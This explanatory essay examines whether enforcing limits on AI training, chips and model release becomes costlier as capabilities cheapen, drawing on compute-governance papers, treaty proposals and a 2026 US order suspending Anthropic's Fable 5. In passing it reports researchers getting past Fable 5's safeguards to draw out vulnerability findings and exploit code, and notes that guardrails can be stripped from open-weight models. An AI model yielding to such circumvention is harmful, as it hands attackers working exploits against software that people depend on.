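# Does Restricting AI Capabilities Cost More to Enforce as They Spread?

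## What it means to restrict an AI capability, and why capabilities get cheaper

Governments restrict artificial intelligence (AI) when they forbid, license or limit the building, sharing or use of AI systems. These rules do little unless somebody enforces them, and enforcement takes money and reduces convenience and privacy. Critics of AI restrictions hold that these burdens must keep growing, because the technology gets cheaper and more people become able to break the rules each year. Supporters answer that the most advanced systems still need very large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few firms make.

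At The New York Times's DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would exempt narrow models, such as voice models and Google DeepMind's protein predictor AlphaFold, and would let companies keep selling access to their existing models. Hendrycks said he had once preferred narrow technical rules, but the companies had blocked them for years, so the intervention now had to be blunter. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing a training ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Whether Hodak is right depends on exactly what the pause forbids and how quickly that becomes easier to do.

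### What there is to restrict

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less computation each time than training, but a successful company will do it billions of times. Both use computing power, or compute, which people count in chips or arithmetic operations.

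Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work). The same model can then run on a cluster of only a few. Barnett concludes that restraining training is much easier than restraining inference, or running the model. The model's weights are also a file, about one terabyte for the leading downloadable models, and Barnett doubts that a state could convince a rival that it had deleted every copy.

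Some developers publish the file containing a model's weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run this open-weight model and strip out its safety guardrails. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) treats the removal of guardrails as a drawback inseparable from the benefits of open weights. A closed model stays on its developer's servers. Customers send requests to it, and the developer can refuse or log those requests, or cut a customer off.

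A restriction can apply at any of five points:

- Governments can cap the production of AI chips, ban their export to some countries, or keep a registry of where each one is.
- They can forbid training runs above a set number of operations, or require approval first, or merely attach duties to them. The European Union's AI Act does the last of these for general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations.
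- They can bar developers from releasing the weights of certain models.
- Access is a matter for the companies that sell it: a rule can oblige AI developers and cloud providers to check who their customers are and turn some away.
- Finally there is use. A law can prohibit a harmful act, or a harmful kind of request, and leave the authorities to find out who did it.

Many more people must obey a restriction at the bottom of that list than one at the top, because only a few manufacturers make the chips, while anybody with a computer might misuse a model.

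Hendrycks's pause applies to training runs, not inference, which by Barnett's reasoning makes it one of the cheaper restrictions to enforce. But if an existing model could already cause a catastrophe, or help build a model that could, pausing new training would not contain it. Enforcers would also have to monitor inference, even on clusters of a few chips, which Barnett thinks could prove prohibitively difficult.

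### Why a given capability gets cheaper

The standard account of the cheapening comes from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They write the performance of a model as a function of the money spent on training it:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the developer's investment in training compute, in dollars. The function f_h converts dollars into operations and represents the price of hardware. The function f_a converts operations into performance p and represents the quality of the training algorithms. Performance is a measured quantity, such as a language model's error in predicting the next word. A capability is a less precisely defined notion, a real-world task that the AI can do, and it may appear abruptly as performance gradually improves.

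Both functions improve with time. Chip makers offer more operations per dollar, and researchers find ways to get a better model out of the same number of operations. As a result, the investment i needed to reach a fixed performance p falls every year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The same improvements also raise the p that a fixed i can reach each year, which they call the performance effect.

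Their example is an image classifier that reaches 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The model accounts for the size of that fall quite well. Pilz and colleagues report that the operations a dollar buys on AI hardware doubled about every two years, which makes a factor of four over the period. They also report that algorithmic progress halved the compute needed for this accuracy every nine months, which makes a factor of about forty. Together that is roughly 160, against an observed fall of at least 200. Most of the cheapening in this case therefore came from algorithms, and a rule that touches only chips would have left the larger cause running. (Image classification is an old and well-studied task, so the exact split should not carry over to today's language models, for which the fall has also been steep: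 the price of using a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 dropped more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024.)

Pilz and colleagues use three developers to illustrate how improving efficiency spreads a capability: a large company that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a firm with a moderate budget, and an individual. Suppose some dangerous Capability X appears once performance passes a certain level, which nobody reaches at first. As efficiency improves, the large company gets there. With further improvement the second firm does too, but by then the large company has moved on to something better. Eventually the individual can afford X as well, even if nobody leaks or sells anything. In a summary of the work, *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the interval between the first developer's success and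 everyone else's a "critical period" and expect it usually to be short.

The simple version assumes that everybody's spending stays constant, that everybody learns of improvements at once, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. All three assumptions are false, and the errors skew the result in different directions. The leading companies have raised their spending much faster than others and keep many of their algorithms secret, so their lead is wider than the model implies. A performance ceiling would narrow that lead. For example, classifiers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more on that task no longer gives anyone a meaningful advantage.

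The third assumption matters most for enforcement. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief takes them, other people no longer have to pay to train the model. They can also use existing models to train their own with less compute. Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, yields comparable ability for much less compute. Fine-tuning, further training of an existing model, typically takes under 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). So diffusion, the growth in the number of people and organisations able to build, obtain or run a capability, can be much faster than the ImageNet arithmetic would predict.

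Another exception is that some dangerous abilities may never need a big training run. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3, its language model of the same year, and that similar biological design tools could matter for bioweapons. Hendrycks also gave AlphaFold as an example of a model the pause would exempt. The exemption makes sense if the pause is meant to prevent the creation of very powerful general systems, but the pause would then do little about the misuse of small specialised ones.

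### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

The access effect and the performance effect have opposite implications for a regulator, depending on the regulator's goal. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes two kinds of goal in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. A frontier target concerns whatever the most advanced models are at the time, such as tracking how fast companies approach human-level AI or limiting how many players can build world-class computing clusters. A fixed-capability target concerns a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the power grid or make smallpox in a garage.

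A regulator enforcing a frontier target can keep watching the few largest and most expensive projects. A fixed-capability target is just as easy to enforce at first, when only those projects can reach the level, but gets harder every year as the cost of reaching it falls sharply. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, and thinks indefinite attempts to keep misusable AI out of bad hands would be invasive and ineffective. Toner also says explicitly that the argument does not apply to frontier targets, a limit that people omit when they quote it against every AI restriction.

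*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many published models would fall under different compute thresholds. About 30 models exceeded the AI Act's fixed threshold of 10²⁵ operations in April 2025, and the forecast for the end of 2028 is between 103 and 306, with a median of 165. By contrast, a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year throughout the period. The forecast has weaknesses, chiefly that the underlying database misses many models well below the frontier, but including those models would raise the count for the fixed threshold further.

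A fixed compute threshold becomes more lenient over time because, through the performance effect, developers can train a better model with 10²⁵ operations each year. A regulator who wants to restrict a fixed level of capability therefore has to keep lowering the threshold. The slowest estimate of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites is a threefold yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach a given capability. At that pace, the threshold would have to fall from 10²⁵ to about 4 × 10²³ operations within three years, and the number of models above it would grow faster than in Kumar and Manning's count.

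Hendrycks's proposed pause on the biggest training runs would be a frontier target at first, and a handful of companies would have to comply. But an indefinite pause stops the lawful frontier where it is, so it would forbid any model better than the best one that existed when the pause started. That is a fixed level of ability. If chips and algorithms kept improving, the cost of passing that level would fall each year, and the pause would slowly turn into a fixed-capability target. Hodak's objection could therefore be wrong in the first year of a pause but right by the fifteenth. How soon it became right would depend on whether the pause also slowed the improvement of chips and algorithms. Barnett expects that any halt longer than a few months would require some restriction on AI research itself.

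### What enforcement costs, and three ways the cost could grow

Enforcement cost is what it takes to keep violations below some chosen level. It has four parts. The public pays for inspectors, registries, investigators and courts. Regulated firms pay for audits, reports and licences, and lose time to delays. People lose lawful uses of the technology that the rule restricts along with unlawful ones. They also lose privacy, because somebody has to look at what they are doing.

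The chosen level of violations affects all four. A government that can live with an occasional breach needs a much smaller enforcement apparatus than one that cannot tolerate a single breach in a decade, and much of the disagreement over AI restrictions is about how many breaches to tolerate. Reducing one part can also increase another. If states do not trust the devices that monitor chips, Barnett notes, their last resort is to switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. That is simple to check, but it gives up all the income and benefit from running models. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect reliable verification tools to let permitted work continue and make monitoring cheaper.

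Privacy, the fourth part, differs from the other three because it depends less on how much compute the authorities watch than on whose it is and how they watch it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) contrasts security cameras in a data centre, which intrude little, with re-running parts of a customer's work to check it, which can intrude a lot. If the authorities ever had to monitor consumer hardware, privacy rights would be directly involved. In the paper's favourable case, inspectors need to cover only the world's 50 largest data centres, though it considers much wider monitoring more likely over time. The "surveillance state" objection is about privacy, so the size of the inspection budget neither proves nor refutes it.

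The claim that enforcement cost "scales with diffusion" can mean three things, and people who argue about it often mean different ones. The plainest is that the total cost rises because more parties can break the rule. Koopmanschap and Barten say this explicitly about monitored facilities, where a lower compute threshold lets more actors breach an agreement and makes enforcement more expensive.

A stronger claim is that the enforcement cost per regulated party rises. This would be true if new parties were harder to find or check than existing ones, as a few chips in a warehouse are harder to find than a data centre with its own power station. The cost need not rise for parties already in the system. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that inspectors monitor each of those parties' chips individually, so a smaller compute requirement does not by itself weaken the regime.

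Or the claim can be that enforcement takes a growing share of the industry's value. This can be false even if the first reading is true. If oversight costs the same for every model, Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies that the total bill for the 10²⁵ line would rise about five and a half times between April 2025 and the end of 2028. They also project that the compute devoted to AI will grow about fourfold a year, or nearly seventyfold in three years. Compute is only a rough stand-in for value, but unless value lags very far behind it, the bill would shrink as a share of the industry's value even as it grew in dollars. Banks and airlines carry regulatory bills that are large in dollars but modest relative to the size of their industries.

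Comparing the burden of enforcement with the industry's value makes sense for spending but not for privacy. A rich industry can fund its own inspectors, but it can't compensate a person whose home computer is inspected, and that person's loss is no smaller because AI companies are making more money.

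## The view that enforcement must keep growing

Hodak's objection is older than Hendrycks's proposal, and early versions of it did not depend on falling prices. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with technological risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, replied that such restrictions would not work at all. He argued that code is intangible and hard to control, that governments were spending heavily to get more computing power, and that a surveillance system covering every risky project in the world would be unworkable and dangerous. If Thierer is right, such a restriction would fail from the start, whether or not prices fall.

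In the later version of this view, a restriction might work for a while. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that monitoring the data centres where developers train models becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. They write that a government would then need "increasingly draconian measures" to keep its restrictions effective.

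### The argument step by step

In its strongest form the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some AI abilities are dangerous, and they stay dangerous. A model that can help a novice make smallpox is no safer because a better model exists.
2. The price of reaching such an ability falls every year.
3. As the price falls, more people and organisations can reach it.
4. The authorities have to watch everyone who can reach it, because a single violator they miss could cause the harm.
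5. So the authorities must watch more people each year, in more private places, and they will still miss more of them.

The claim that the price is falling has the best evidence. Barnett collects estimates of how much the compute needed to reach a given ability falls each year, and they range from threefold to sixtyfold. Over three years, those rates compound to falls of 27-fold and 216,000-fold, so people who make this argument can be badly wrong about the speed and still right about the direction. They also have good reason to expect newcomers to benefit from the lower price, since, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, many organisations publish their complete code, data and training methods.

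It is less clear that a dangerous ability stays dangerous, because defences improve too. Toner has met people who argue that only the most advanced models matter, since a defender with the newest model can beat an attacker with an older one. She thinks this defence can work to some extent in some cases. If it worked fully, governments could let old abilities spread without worry.

The argument depends most on the premise that the authorities must watch everybody. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best defence of it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if governments closed physics departments and confiscated window panes, some people would still build bombs. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction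 whatever the punishment. One in a million of the world's eight billion people is 8,000. The police would not know who these people were, so they would have to monitor everyone closely enough to catch the preparations.

The four premises imply that the authorities must watch more people, but the conclusion follows only if newcomers are also harder to find than existing violators. Koopmanschap and Barten, who favour international limits on AI, say that small computing facilities are harder to find because they look like ordinary buildings, employ fewer people and leave fewer records than large ones.

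### A bomb that needs less and less uranium

Toner's bomb is a closer match for AI than Bostrom's because it starts out expensive, whereas his is cheap from the day of its discovery. In the world she describes, nuclear engineers keep reducing how much uranium a small bomb requires and how far they must enrich it. At first governments can manage by tracking only large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. But ordinary soil contains a little uranium, so eventually anyone with a big enough plot of land could extract enough for a bomb and would come under scrutiny. Toner expects the controls to become "more and more invasive" and "less and less effective".

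She was answering a paper by Hendrycks, Alexandr Wang and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. They proposed to indefinitely keep terrorists from getting AI that they could use for catastrophic attacks. They would track advanced chips, secure the weights of dangerous models, and build in safeguards to make a model less useful to an attacker.

Toner applies the uranium story to that goal, a fixed-capability target, and especially to attempts lasting more than a couple of years. As well as frontier targets, she excludes the danger that AI systems themselves escape human control. She also supports short delays, which give society time to prepare. The same tool can therefore be hopeless for one purpose and reasonable for another. Chip export controls, she writes, are useless for stopping somebody from stacking eight GPUs in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build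 a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips. (The Hendrycks of that paper is a much better target for her argument than the Hendrycks who wants to pause the biggest training runs.)

The weakness of the comparison is that uranium is already in the soil of everyone's garden, while a machine that can train a powerful model is not yet in everyone's house. As evidence of how fast this is changing, Toner notes that people can often run something on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop a couple of years after it needed a world-class cluster. But someone with far more compute must first train a model that fits on the laptop and release its weights. A government could therefore restrict the release of weights before it had to inspect laptops, and critics of restriction expect governments to do that next.

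### From chip controls to release licences

Kapoor and Narayanan describe the expected sequence in a 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They wrote it in reply to Derek Thompson, a writer who had argued that AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release.

Kapoor and Narayanan begin with nuclear weapons, the usual example of successful restriction. Restricting them took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the restrictions were at least somewhat enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no equivalent physical bottleneck in AI. The core techniques are well known, and they think rivals, especially states, can match the best models within months.

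The demands escalate from chip export controls, which Kapoor and Narayanan consider a modest intervention. Such controls do little to keep a dangerous ability from the public if anyone can download an open-weight model or buy access to a closed one. A government that is serious about keeping it from the public must therefore restrict open weights, and then access to closed models. This requires a licensing system with continuing authority over which models developers may release. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that officials would soon be deciding which AI research people may share. They challenge supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop, for example whether they would limit the movement of researchers between countries.

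This view is partly a logical argument and partly a prediction about politics. The argument holds if the goal is to keep a given capability from everyone who might misuse it, since each new restriction closes a route that the previous one left open. A government with a more modest goal, such as slowing a rival state's largest projects, could stop after restricting chips.

The prediction has some support from people with different sympathies. In *Locked Down* (2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht describes what a security official will ask once the first restriction is in place. The official will want to know whether people can train the guardrails out of an open model or distil a closed one through its public interface, and whether a customer could get around the safeguards or a thief could break into the data centre. Developers can answer only that these things are unlikely or would take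 time, and Leicht doubts that this will satisfy the official. He says the US government accepted the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 only after long negotiations over the classifiers that make it refuse dangerous requests. Developers can't offer that kind of assurance for open weights. An article in Lawfare similarly argues that if officials approve models partly because of built-in safeguards, and anyone can strip those safeguards from an open model, the bar for releasing one may be prohibitively high.

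Kapoor and Narayanan's second objection does not depend on rising costs. A policy that relies on keeping AI expensive could fail suddenly if researchers found a much cheaper way to train models. The damage would be worse if governments had relied on the restriction and neglected society's resilience, its ability to absorb attacks and recover. Enforcement could be cheap until the discovery and then stop working, so low costs today are not evidence that a restriction will last.

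The claim that AI lacks a physical bottleneck is more doubtful. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) compares advanced chips to enriched uranium, a finite physical input that few countries have in quantity. It puts the United States and China's combined share of the world's AI compute at more than two-thirds. It still considers the nuclear comparison misleading, because AI has no sharp line between civil and military programmes. Training a frontier model does require a scarce physical input, but the escalation Kapoor and Narayanan describe comes from copying finished models, which does not.

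### The comparison with cryptography

Cryptography may be a better comparison than nuclear weapons, because governments once controlled it and then lost control as it got cheap. For about thirty years after the Second World War, the US government had a near-monopoly on advanced cryptography. The work required special machines or mainframe computers costing millions of dollars, so only a few institutions could do it, and the government could put pressure on each of them. In the late 1970s academic researchers published new methods, including the encryption algorithm RSA. Personal computers were too slow to make much use of RSA until the early 1990s, but the controls collapsed within about a decade after that. AI models share the important features of being expensive to create and almost free to copy, and they need less expensive hardware every year.

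Kapoor and Narayanan cite the encryption controls as a warning against restricting AI, but some people who accept the comparison draw the opposite lesson. Encryption mostly protects its users, so the public benefited when the government failed to restrict it. If cheap computers had helped codebreakers more than codemakers, every improvement in home computers would have exposed more bank accounts and state secrets, and early control would look wise. People who expect AI to help attackers more than defenders therefore want governments to act before dangerous abilities become cheaper to develop. The biggest developers will probably reach such an ability first, and for a while only they will need monitoring. Governments could use that time to protect model weights from theft and to slow the spread of better algorithms. These measures would only delay the ability's spread, because other researchers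 will make the same discoveries, so a lasting restriction would also need enforcement against newcomers.

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development. He similarly thinks that control through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. He considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, so he recommends acting soon, while the measures are still fairly cheap.

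Barnett's own fallback measures look a lot like the future the critics describe. If people learned to train dangerous models across many small clusters, governments might cap the memory of unmonitored clusters, then lower the maximum size of such clusters, then ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic or assign intelligence agencies to the problem. To keep algorithms from improving, they might track AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Barnett hopes that limits on research would slow the fall in the price of training and so reduce the need for the other measures. This addresses the premise that the price must keep falling, but it means restricting what people may investigate and publish, which is among the things the critics most want to avoid.

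### Where the argument can fail

If everyone who wants an ability must buy something from a handful of suppliers, the premise that authorities must watch everyone fails. They can watch the suppliers instead, even as the price falls and the number of potential violators grows. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this holds for new AI chips, because inspectors can follow each one from the factory to a monitored building, and that tracking still works when a violation requires less compute.

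A chokepoint in chip production doesn't restrict chips that buyers have already hidden. Suppose the hidden stock never grows and is just large enough for one forbidden training run. If the compute needed for such a run falls threefold a year and the chips keep working, the same stock can support 27 runs three years later. The chokepoint also doesn't stop people from downloading a published model. It can therefore defeat the argument that enforcement must keep growing to restrict training, but not the argument that it must keep growing to restrict copying.

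Deterrence is another reason to doubt the same premise. If most potential violators have something to lose, the authorities can deter them by catching some and punishing those severely. Bostrom's undeterrable minority is an objection, but it matters much less when few people have access to the ability. At his figure of one undeterrable person in a million, a thousand potential violators would include an average of 0.001 such people, and the expected number reaches one only when a million people can break the rule. This arithmetic is crude, since the fraction is a guess and people who seek out a dangerous ability are not a random sample. Still, it suggests that deterrence could work for a long time before diffusion makes it inadequate.

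The size of the harm also matters. Bostrom does not think every danger calls for constant surveillance. He notes that in a case like severe global warming, governments can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. AI-assisted fraud is closer to that case, while an engineered pandemic is closer to the glass-and-battery bomb.

A third reply is that the authorities must indeed watch everybody, but that doing so will not be expensive. Bostrom describes a system in which each person wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software checks the recordings for suspicious activity. He calculates that at about $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would take less than 1% of global output, and savings on ordinary crime might pay for it. Leicht makes a related claim about AI, that a government controlling the chips and the most advanced models could use those models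 to monitor everyone else's, so control could be stable. If they are right, public spending need not keep growing as a share of the economy, though the loss of privacy would be enormous. Leicht's scenario also has a problem abroad, because he says the leading open models are Chinese, and the US government cannot order a Chinese company to withhold its weights.

If the restrictions apply only to frontier models, and move as the frontier does, the argument fails at its first step, because the falling price of a given ability adds nobody to the list of parties to watch. The regulator must then stop restricting last year's frontier models. That may be acceptable if the danger lies in systems more capable than any that exist. But a government that shared Barnett's worry about models that could help to build dangerous successors would have to keep restricting those models after the frontier had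 moved past them, and so would again be trying to contain a fixed ability as its price fell.

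## The view that control of chips keeps enforcement affordable

People who want to restrict AI through chips accept much of what the critics say, including that no government could watch every copy of a model. They rely instead on the few suppliers that anyone building a frontier model has to buy from.

### Four properties of compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) gave this view its standard form in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that four properties make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models. It is detectable, because large-scale AI work often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. It is excludable, because chips are physical objects that suppliers can refuse to hand over. It is quantifiable, so rules can set numerical limits that inspectors can check. Its supply chain is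 also concentrated, with a few companies dominating several steps.

If large data centres are hard to hide, a few inspectors can have a high chance of discovering any given violation. If a supplier can refuse a sale, the government can prevent some violations and has fewer to investigate later. A numerical limit avoids long arguments about whether a particular model is dangerous. Most important for the dispute over diffusion, the number of companies that make advanced chips does not rise when training gets cheaper.

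Most of these advantages apply only to compute in large quantities. A hall with ten thousand chips is easy to detect, but a few chips in an office are not. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from the rules, partly to protect privacy. They say their approach is limited by progress in algorithms and hardware, and by small specialised models with dangerous abilities. They also advise governments to review the list of controlled technologies periodically. Their proposal is therefore much better suited to restricting frontier capabilities than to keeping everyone from gaining one fixed ability.

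They also describe ways to build enforcement into the hardware. Chip makers could limit how fast chips communicate with each other, so that nobody could join enough of them for a huge training run. Or they could design chips that can't start a risky run until several parties consent. Once engineers have designed such a limit, adding it to the millionth chip costs little more than adding it to the first. But some of these ideas still need fundamental research, and every chip sold in the meantime will lack them.

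### The supply chain, stage by stage

AI chips pass through the hands of very few companies at first and of many more later on:

| Stage | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits | One company, ASML in the Netherlands |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | Three companies: TSMC in Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, Samsung and Intel. SMIC in China makes AI chips with older machines |
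| High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data | Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Chip design | About half a dozen large designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei |
| Cloud operators, which own the chips and rent them out | A few giants, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and a large number of smaller firms |

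A rule for ASML concerns a single company, but it works slowly. If the Dutch government stops a sale today, the buyer will make fewer chips in a few years, but the machines it already owns will keep running. A rule for cloud operators can take effect within hours, since an operator can cut a customer off, but it has to reach many more firms in many more countries. So a rule is cheapest to enforce at the points in the supply chain furthest from the conduct the government wants to stop.

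The early stages are also mostly outside the United States, so Washington needs the cooperation of the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea to use them as chokepoints. A country that loses access has a strong reason to build its own suppliers, and Sastry and colleagues list this "decoupling" among the risks. If China succeeded, each stage would still have only a handful of firms, but the chokepoints would be much less useful because some of those firms would answer to a government with no interest in enforcing American rules.

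### Knowing where the chips are

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, is the paper Toner was answering with her uranium story. Its plan to keep dangerous AI from terrorists has three parts, one of which is compute security. Governments would reliably know where high-end chips are and stop smugglers from taking them to rogue actors. They would monitor shipments, keep inventories, and use chips that report their location. This approach is modeled on controls on fissile material and chemical weapons ingredients. To restrain rival superpowers, the paper relies on deterrence instead.

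Compute security would make it expensive for a terrorist group to assemble a large cluster. The plan relies on its other two parts, secure weights and built-in safeguards, to stop a group that only wants to run a finished model.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, wants something much stricter, because it fears that any superintelligent AI would kill everyone, whoever built it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advocate on the book's website making it illegal for an individual to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s, the Nvidia chip that was standard in 2024. Nine of them would cost at least $270,000. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the figure is a guess, but argue that it is better to hamper a few people's projects with a limit that is too low than to set one so high that it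 could kill everybody. They also want to ban some AI research.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into a draft treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty sets the limit at 16 H100-equivalents, the combined computing power of 16 H100 chips, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place or linked by fast connections. The limit also covers memory, so that a developer can't easily spread a forbidden run over many small groups of chips.

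Within 120 days each country would have to move all larger clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips and their locations. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, a limit slightly below what some leading open models of 2025 needed. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no approval.

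One clause of the treaty aims to limit the cost of inspection by barring countries from spreading their chips over more sites than inspectors can cover. They must also consolidate their chips further if the treaty's technical body asks them to. Much of the expense falls instead on the chips' owners. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States government might use its constitutional power to take private property for public use, in which case it would have to pay compensation.

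Scher and colleagues also insist on finding the chips that already exist. They argue that waiting for newer, monitored chips to make up most of the world's compute is not enough, because the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, and a small share of a very large total can still be dangerous.

### Why the limit would have to fall

Scher and colleagues do not expect 16 chips to remain a safe number. They assume that the compute needed for training falls threefold each year, which is also Barnett's slowest estimate. To give the same assurance, the size of cluster that inspectors must monitor would have to shrink just as fast. They estimate that 16 H100s take around a week to perform 10²² operations. A run of 10²⁴ operations would therefore take about two years, but after three years of progress at this rate, the same chips could match its result in roughly four weeks.

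If the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues don't know whether anyone could monitor those computers, and they think trying to would be morally undesirable. Narayanan and Kapoor predict a similar future, but Scher and colleagues want the restrictions.

They propose to slow the trend by banning research that makes general AI more capable. The ban would also cover research that could defeat the treaty's verification. They worry about sudden jumps even more than about the steady decline, since a jump might come with no warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people could learn how to build more efficient language models by studying existing ones, even if nobody trained a new one.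 The plan therefore depends on the research ban, because without it the limit on chips would have to keep falling until it covered the chips in people's homes.

Lowering the limit would also be politically awkward. The head of the treaty's technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. The two rivals would have to agree on a new cut every year or so, and each cut would affect more of their own companies and universities than the one before.

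### The Fable order

So far these are proposals. In June 2026 the US government restricted a frontier model, which showed how quickly it can do so when one company holds the model on its own servers.

Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, released Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before sending either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the time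 allowed for compliance at roughly 90 minutes.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The company complied, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff, while the controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

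The order was triggered by a report that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made the model identify software vulnerabilities, in one case with code that exploited the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that when the company tested other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the government has not published its own analysis. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the order followed from an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026).

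Enforcement took the state very little effort. Lutnick sent one letter, with no inspectors and no formal sign-off from other departments, and the model was gone the same evening. Users bore the burden, including Americans, who lost access even though the order covered foreigners, because the company could not tell them apart. Forbidding something to everyone is much easier than forbidding it only to some people. Some of the loss is lasting, because Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests than before. The company also promised the government early access to its most capable models, as well as staff and compute for testing them.

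People who want a pause found the episode encouraging. Liron Shapira, who hosts an online debate show about AI risk, argued in *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable* that it proved the government can stop a frontier model, though he said officials had done it "like a clown show". He is right that nobody can now call such an order impossible. The threat of one may also have some effect by itself. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, and Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of models.

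But the order tested only the easiest kind of enforcement. Anthropic obeyed openly, so nobody had to detect a violation. The order restricted access but left the company free to train a successor. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, a letter three days later could not have recalled them. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests, came from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Lutnick had no power to order it offline.

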